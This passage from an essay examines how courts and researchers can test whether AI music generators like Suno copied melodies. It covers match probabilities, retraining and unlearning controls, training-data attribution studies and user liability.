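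The Munich judges ruled out chance because Suno's outputs matched the songs at such length. The same court had reasoned similarly in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, finding the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance, according to PwC's *LG München*. This reasoning is clearly right for a page of verbatim lyrics. For a melody, its strength depends on how often an unrelated tune would match well enough to suggest copying, and nobody has measured that.

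### Counting the tries

At two recordings per prompt, GEMA's 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" gave it 352 chances of a match, and its four prompts for "Mambo No. 5" gave it eight. If an unrelated setting of the words has a probability p of matching the original tune, the chance of at least one match in n recordings is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1 in 10,000, that comes to about 3.5 percent for 176 prompts and 0.08 percent for four. The table shows how the result changes with p. Its last column gives the expected number of coincidental matches across all 3,779 prompts in Suno's exhibits, most of which concerned other songs.

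| Assumed rate per recording | At least one match, 4 prompts | At least one match, 176 prompts | Expected matches, 3,779 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 97% | 76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 30% | 7.6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% | 3.5% | 0.76 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 0.035% | 0.008 |

The last column matters because GEMA may have tried many songs and sued over the ones that matched. If coincidental matches occurred at a rate of 1 in 1,000, six would be unremarkable. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of six or more would be roughly 1 in 7,000.

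Coincidental matches are more likely when music uses common vocabulary. Suppose a melody usually leaves three plausible choices for the next note. An unrelated tune would then match eight notes in a row once in 3^8, or 6,561, attempts. If the style is so conventional that it leaves only two choices, the tune would match once in 256 attempts. Over 352 recordings, the chance of at least one match is about 5 percent with three choices and 75 percent with two. Schlager and disco are conventional styles, and a generator is designed to favor likely continuations, so it is realistic to assume few effective choices.

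Longer matches are less likely to be coincidences, and the chance falls much faster with length than it rises with the number of recordings. With two choices per note, a 16-note match happens once in 65,536 attempts, so the chance of finding one among 352 recordings is about 0.5 percent. If the plaintiff also counts tunes with one different note, the chance rises to about 9 percent. Real notes are not independent choices, so these figures only illustrate why the number of tries matters so little for a match as long as the one in "Forever Young".

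The number of matches is informative too. If each recording had a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching by coincidence, two or more of 352 recordings would match 0.06 percent of the time. If GEMA's other outputs matched as it claimed, the complete set would have been better evidence than the single best output.

The probability that a match was a coincidence depends on both the 3.5 percent chance of getting a coincidental match and how likely it was, before the match was found, that the model had memorized the song. Suppose a memorized song always shows up at least once in 352 recordings. If the model has memorized half of all comparable hits, a match means about a 97 percent chance of memorization. If it has memorized only one obscure song in 1,000, the same match means about a 3 percent chance. The same evidence could therefore be convincing for "Atemlos" but nearly worthless for a little-known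 country song.

### Running the model without the song

For a human songwriter, independent creation is a claim about what went on in someone's head. For a model, it can be an experiment, because a developer can train the model again without the song and see what it produces. Choi, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, define a training item's influence in these terms:

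influence = loss(output, model without the item) − loss(output, full model).

The loss is lower when a model assigns the output a higher probability. The same idea applies to how often a model produces an output. If the full model produces a certain chorus in one out of 20 outputs and the model trained without the song produces it in one out of 10,000, training on the song made the chorus 500 times more likely.

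The training data a developer leaves out has to fit the claim. A record label would want a model trained without its recording, while a songwriter would need one trained without any version of the song, including covers and karaoke tracks.

The experiment also doesn't quite answer the legal question. If a model trained without the song produces the same chorus, perhaps because the tune is conventional, coincidence becomes plausible but isn't proven. The model trained on the song may still have retrieved the chorus from memory, just as a songwriter can copy a tune that he might have written on his own.

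Retraining a commercial model for every disputed song would be extremely expensive. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller version of the experiment in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*. They further trained the open generators MusicGen and InspireMusic on 30,000 ten-second segments of music and estimated which segments mattered most to particular outputs. They then repeated the training without the top 3,000 segments and, for comparison, without 3,000 random ones.

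Removing the top segments made the targeted outputs less likely. In the smaller MusicGen model, with the better of the two scoring methods tested this way, the average probability of each token fell by about 0.7 percent more for the targeted prompt than for similar outputs. Compounded over 2,000 tokens, or ten seconds of MusicGen audio, this makes an exact output about two million times less likely. But 3,000 segments are a tenth of the training set, so the result is weak evidence about any single song. The effect of removing one item can vary from one training run to the next, but it should be easier to detect for a song that the model has memorized, which is the situation a court would care about.

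A less compute-intensive approach is to make a trained model unlearn the song. *No Encore* (2025) tried two ways to do this with MusicGen. One reverses the usual training objective, so that the model gets worse at predicting the selected music. The other pairs the prompts with the wrong music to break their link to the selected music.

Both kinds of altered model would be imperfect controls in court. A model altered to avoid a tune might also avoid notes that a model never trained on the tune would produce, which would make the original model's output look more like copying. Breaking the link between a prompt and the tune has the opposite problem, because the melody could still be in the model and another prompt could bring it out.

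### Controls that don't require another model

GEMA's test would have been much stronger if it had included songs that Suno had never trained on. A plaintiff could commission new, unreleased songs in the same genres, enter their lyrics, titles and style labels in the same way, and count how often the output matches the original tune. That would give an estimate of how often such matches happen by coincidence.

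When a test finds no matches in n recordings, the true match rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 recordings with no matches. Munich Regional Court I recorded a subscription price of $30 a month for 2,000 tracks, so 30,000 would have cost $450. Comparing them would cost far more, although software could discard the obvious mismatches. Researchers often use unseen music as a baseline, but no such test appears in the Munich judgment or the American rulings so far.

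Suno's v6 models could provide a rough control if they were trained without the six songs. GEMA could enter its old prompts and see whether the melodies still appear. If they do, the result would be hard to interpret because v6 may have learned from users' tracks. If they don't, that still wouldn't prove that earlier models copied the songs, since Suno could have added a filter or changed the models' design.

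Comparing existing outputs with songs they are not alleged to copy takes almost no effort. If Suno's "Forever Young" outputs are nearly as close to other 1980s synth-pop choruses as they are to Alphaville's song, their similarity to Alphaville's song is weak evidence of copying. The comparison should exclude lyrics, which would make Alphaville's song look closer regardless of the melody.

A complete log of prompts and outputs would help with all of these tests, preferably with the number of tries fixed in advance. Suno's stored outputs could probably have provided such a log in the Munich case.

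A musicologist who already knows "Forever Young" may hear its tune in a blurred vocal line. Blind transcription, done by someone who doesn't know which song is in dispute, would make this less likely. The lyrics would reveal the song, so an engineer would first have to replace the singing with a plain tone. None of the courts discussed so far has reported using this procedure. Comparing transcriptions made separately by two people would also show how uncertain the notes are.

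### The October 2026 audit

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* addresses the problem by keeping a record of what goes into each generation. Kim and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at the South Korean company Neutune, built a generator called MixAudio that takes recordings instead of text. It produces stems, the separate instrument parts of a track. A short clip sets the sound of each stem, and an optional mix of existing parts, called the context, sets the harmony and tempo.

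Researchers tested whether the recorded inputs shaped the music by changing one input while holding the other fixed. Replacing the clip raised the output's similarity in timbre to the new clip from 0.63 to 0.89, while its harmony barely changed. Replacing the context raised the output's harmonic correlation with the new context from 0.00 to 0.21, about as high as for real parts, while its timbre barely changed. These well-controlled experiments show that an input caused a feature of the output, which a similarity score alone cannot establish.

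The record can't account for music the model memorized in training, so Kim and colleagues also searched for copies. They generated 994 stems, half with inputs from the training set and half with inputs from tracks not used in training. Four programs searched the training data for the closest match to each stem. The researchers set each program's threshold to flag the top 5 percent of the stems made from unseen tracks.

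Three authors then listened to all 171 flagged stems without knowing which program had flagged them. They agreed on the category for 84 percent of the matches and settled the rest by majority vote or by listening together. Synthesizers were the hardest to judge because a filter sweep can sound like an extra note. The listeners confirmed 32 copies.

| Detector | Stems flagged | Confirmed copies found (of 32) |
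|---|---|---|
| musicDNA, Neutune's own program for recognizing versions of a song | 59 | 29 |
| CLEWS, another version-recognition program | 60 | 22 |
| CLAP, a general audio embedding | 56 | 1 |
| Token matching, as in MusicGen's audit | 4 | 0 |

MusicDNA found 91 percent of the confirmed copies, but half of its alarms were false. The 91 percent also overstates its detection rate, because nobody listened to the stems that none of the four programs had flagged. For 31 of the 32 copies, the training set contained the same recording under two registrations. The user's clip came from one, and the search found the other, so the similarity could have come from the clip itself rather than from memorization. The test therefore mostly measured how well programs recognize a nearly identical recording. It included no case of a melody copied with different instruments, which is what a songwriter most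 needs to find.

The remaining copy was the only one whose owner was missing from the input record. Given inputs it had encountered in training, the model reproduced another track's recording. The researchers generated the stem eight more times with this context, using different random seeds, and the copy appeared every time. It appeared in none of the eight attempts without the context. If the context had made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 12,870. The sixteen runs therefore showed that the context triggered the copy, but they did not show what a model trained without that recording would have done.

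The audit found no unrecorded copies among the 497 stems generated from unseen tracks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6 percent. It included no vocals or lyrics. Kim and colleagues expect that generating vocals and accepting lyrics would produce copied compositions, so their low count offers little reassurance to a company whose users type in the words of famous songs.

### Tracing an output back to its training data

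Training-data attribution is an attempt to estimate which recordings influenced an output without retraining the model with each one removed. Choi and colleagues, at Sony AI, adapted a shortcut from image research for a music model trained on 115,000 tracks. They make the model unlearn the output, then measure which training tracks it has become worse at predicting. For one output, this takes about 20 minutes on one high-end chip, plus five hours on eight chips to check the whole training set. At that rate, analyzing all 676 recordings from GEMA's prompts for the six songs would take roughly 27,000 chip-hours.

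The researchers tested the method by unlearning 40 training tracks, and in the best setup each track was the one most affected by its own removal. That suggests the method would identify an exact copy. In an earlier setup, the silence used to pad short tracks distorted the results so much that the correct track ranked around 6,600th on average. For the 16 new songs they generated, the researchers had no known answer to check against. Complete Music Update called the gap between a headline about the research and what the paper demonstrates "fairly big".

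A later test by some of the same researchers, reported in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (Serrà, Goswami and colleagues, 2026), was discouraging. It used small images, which made retraining practical. The researchers removed the items that each method identified as influential, retrained the model from scratch, and checked whether the pictures changed more than after random removals. The method that Choi's team had adapted scored between 0.51 and 0.55 on average, where 0.5 is chance. The new method from Serrà's team scored between 0.76 and 0.90, but nobody has shown that this improvement carries over to music.

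Some methods barely respond to the output. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, found one that ranked training segments almost identically for thousands of different outputs. They also compared four methods against results from actually retraining a piano model, and the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.32.

In experiments with MusicGen and InspireMusic, Han and colleagues split each score into influence on all outputs, influence on a group of similar outputs and influence on one particular output. With one method, 65 percent of the variation in scores was common to every output and another 17 percent was common to a group. A plaintiff's song could therefore score high against a disputed track simply because it scores high against every track. The shared parts were much smaller with other methods, so an expert would have to justify the choice of method as well as report the score.

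*TrueMuse* (Yu and Liu, 2026) tested whether similarity programs could find the known sources of AI-generated music. It gave generators extra training on a few selected clips, used them to produce new music, and hid the clips among 228,000 unrelated ones. On average, the programs ranked the right clip in their top ten 47 percent of the time when the training targeted an instrument, but only 24 percent of the time when it targeted a melody. Both rates are far better than chance, but neither is close to what a court should accept as identification. Some of the misses may have occurred because the output didn't contain the melody, which extra training doesn't guarantee.

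Even a perfect attribution method would prove only copying in fact. A drum recording might strongly influence an output that takes nothing protected from it, and a song that sounds like the output might have had little influence on it. These methods are therefore better suited to identifying songs for a musicologist to compare, or perhaps to dividing royalties under an agreement, than to proving infringement.

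### When the user supplied the words or the recording

Suno argued in Munich that it was not responsible for the outputs because they came mainly from GEMA's prompts, according to the law firm CMS. The court held Suno liable, not the user, Reed Smith reports. The ruling is persuasive on the facts, because GEMA was suing over the melody and Suno's model supplied it.

An American court might look more closely at who made the copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the federal appeals court in New York held that customers, not the cable company, made the copies when they pressed "record" on a remote video recorder. Suno or Udio could argue that a user who enters the lyrics and title of "Forever Young" has made a similar choice. But the cable customers got the program they chose, whereas someone who enters lyrics may want a new tune and cannot know that the model will return the old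 one. The comparison works better for a user who keeps generating until the original melody appears. The company might still be liable for helping the user infringe, depending on what it knew and intended.

Uploaded audio changes the evidence more than lyrics do. Suno lets users upload sample recordings, and if someone uploads a hit and the output repeats its chorus, the match is not evidence that the model memorized the song, because it could have taken the melody from the upload. In that case the user chose the protected material, although the company's software still made the new copy. A developer that stores uploads with their outputs could show where the melody came from.

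Generating the song again without the upload can mislead a court about where a disputed melody came from. MixAudio's one unrecorded copy disappeared when the researchers removed the context, even though the copied recording was not among the inputs. The context had only triggered the copy. A court should therefore check whether the upload itself contains the disputed melody. If it doesn't, the melody probably came from the model, even if it appears only with that upload.

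In American law, distributing an infringing copy can itself be infringement, so a user who releases the track may also be liable to the songwriter, even if the user has never heard the song and the melody came from the model's training data. Suno's paid subscriptions allow commercial use of the tracks, but Suno can't grant rights in a melody that somebody else owns.
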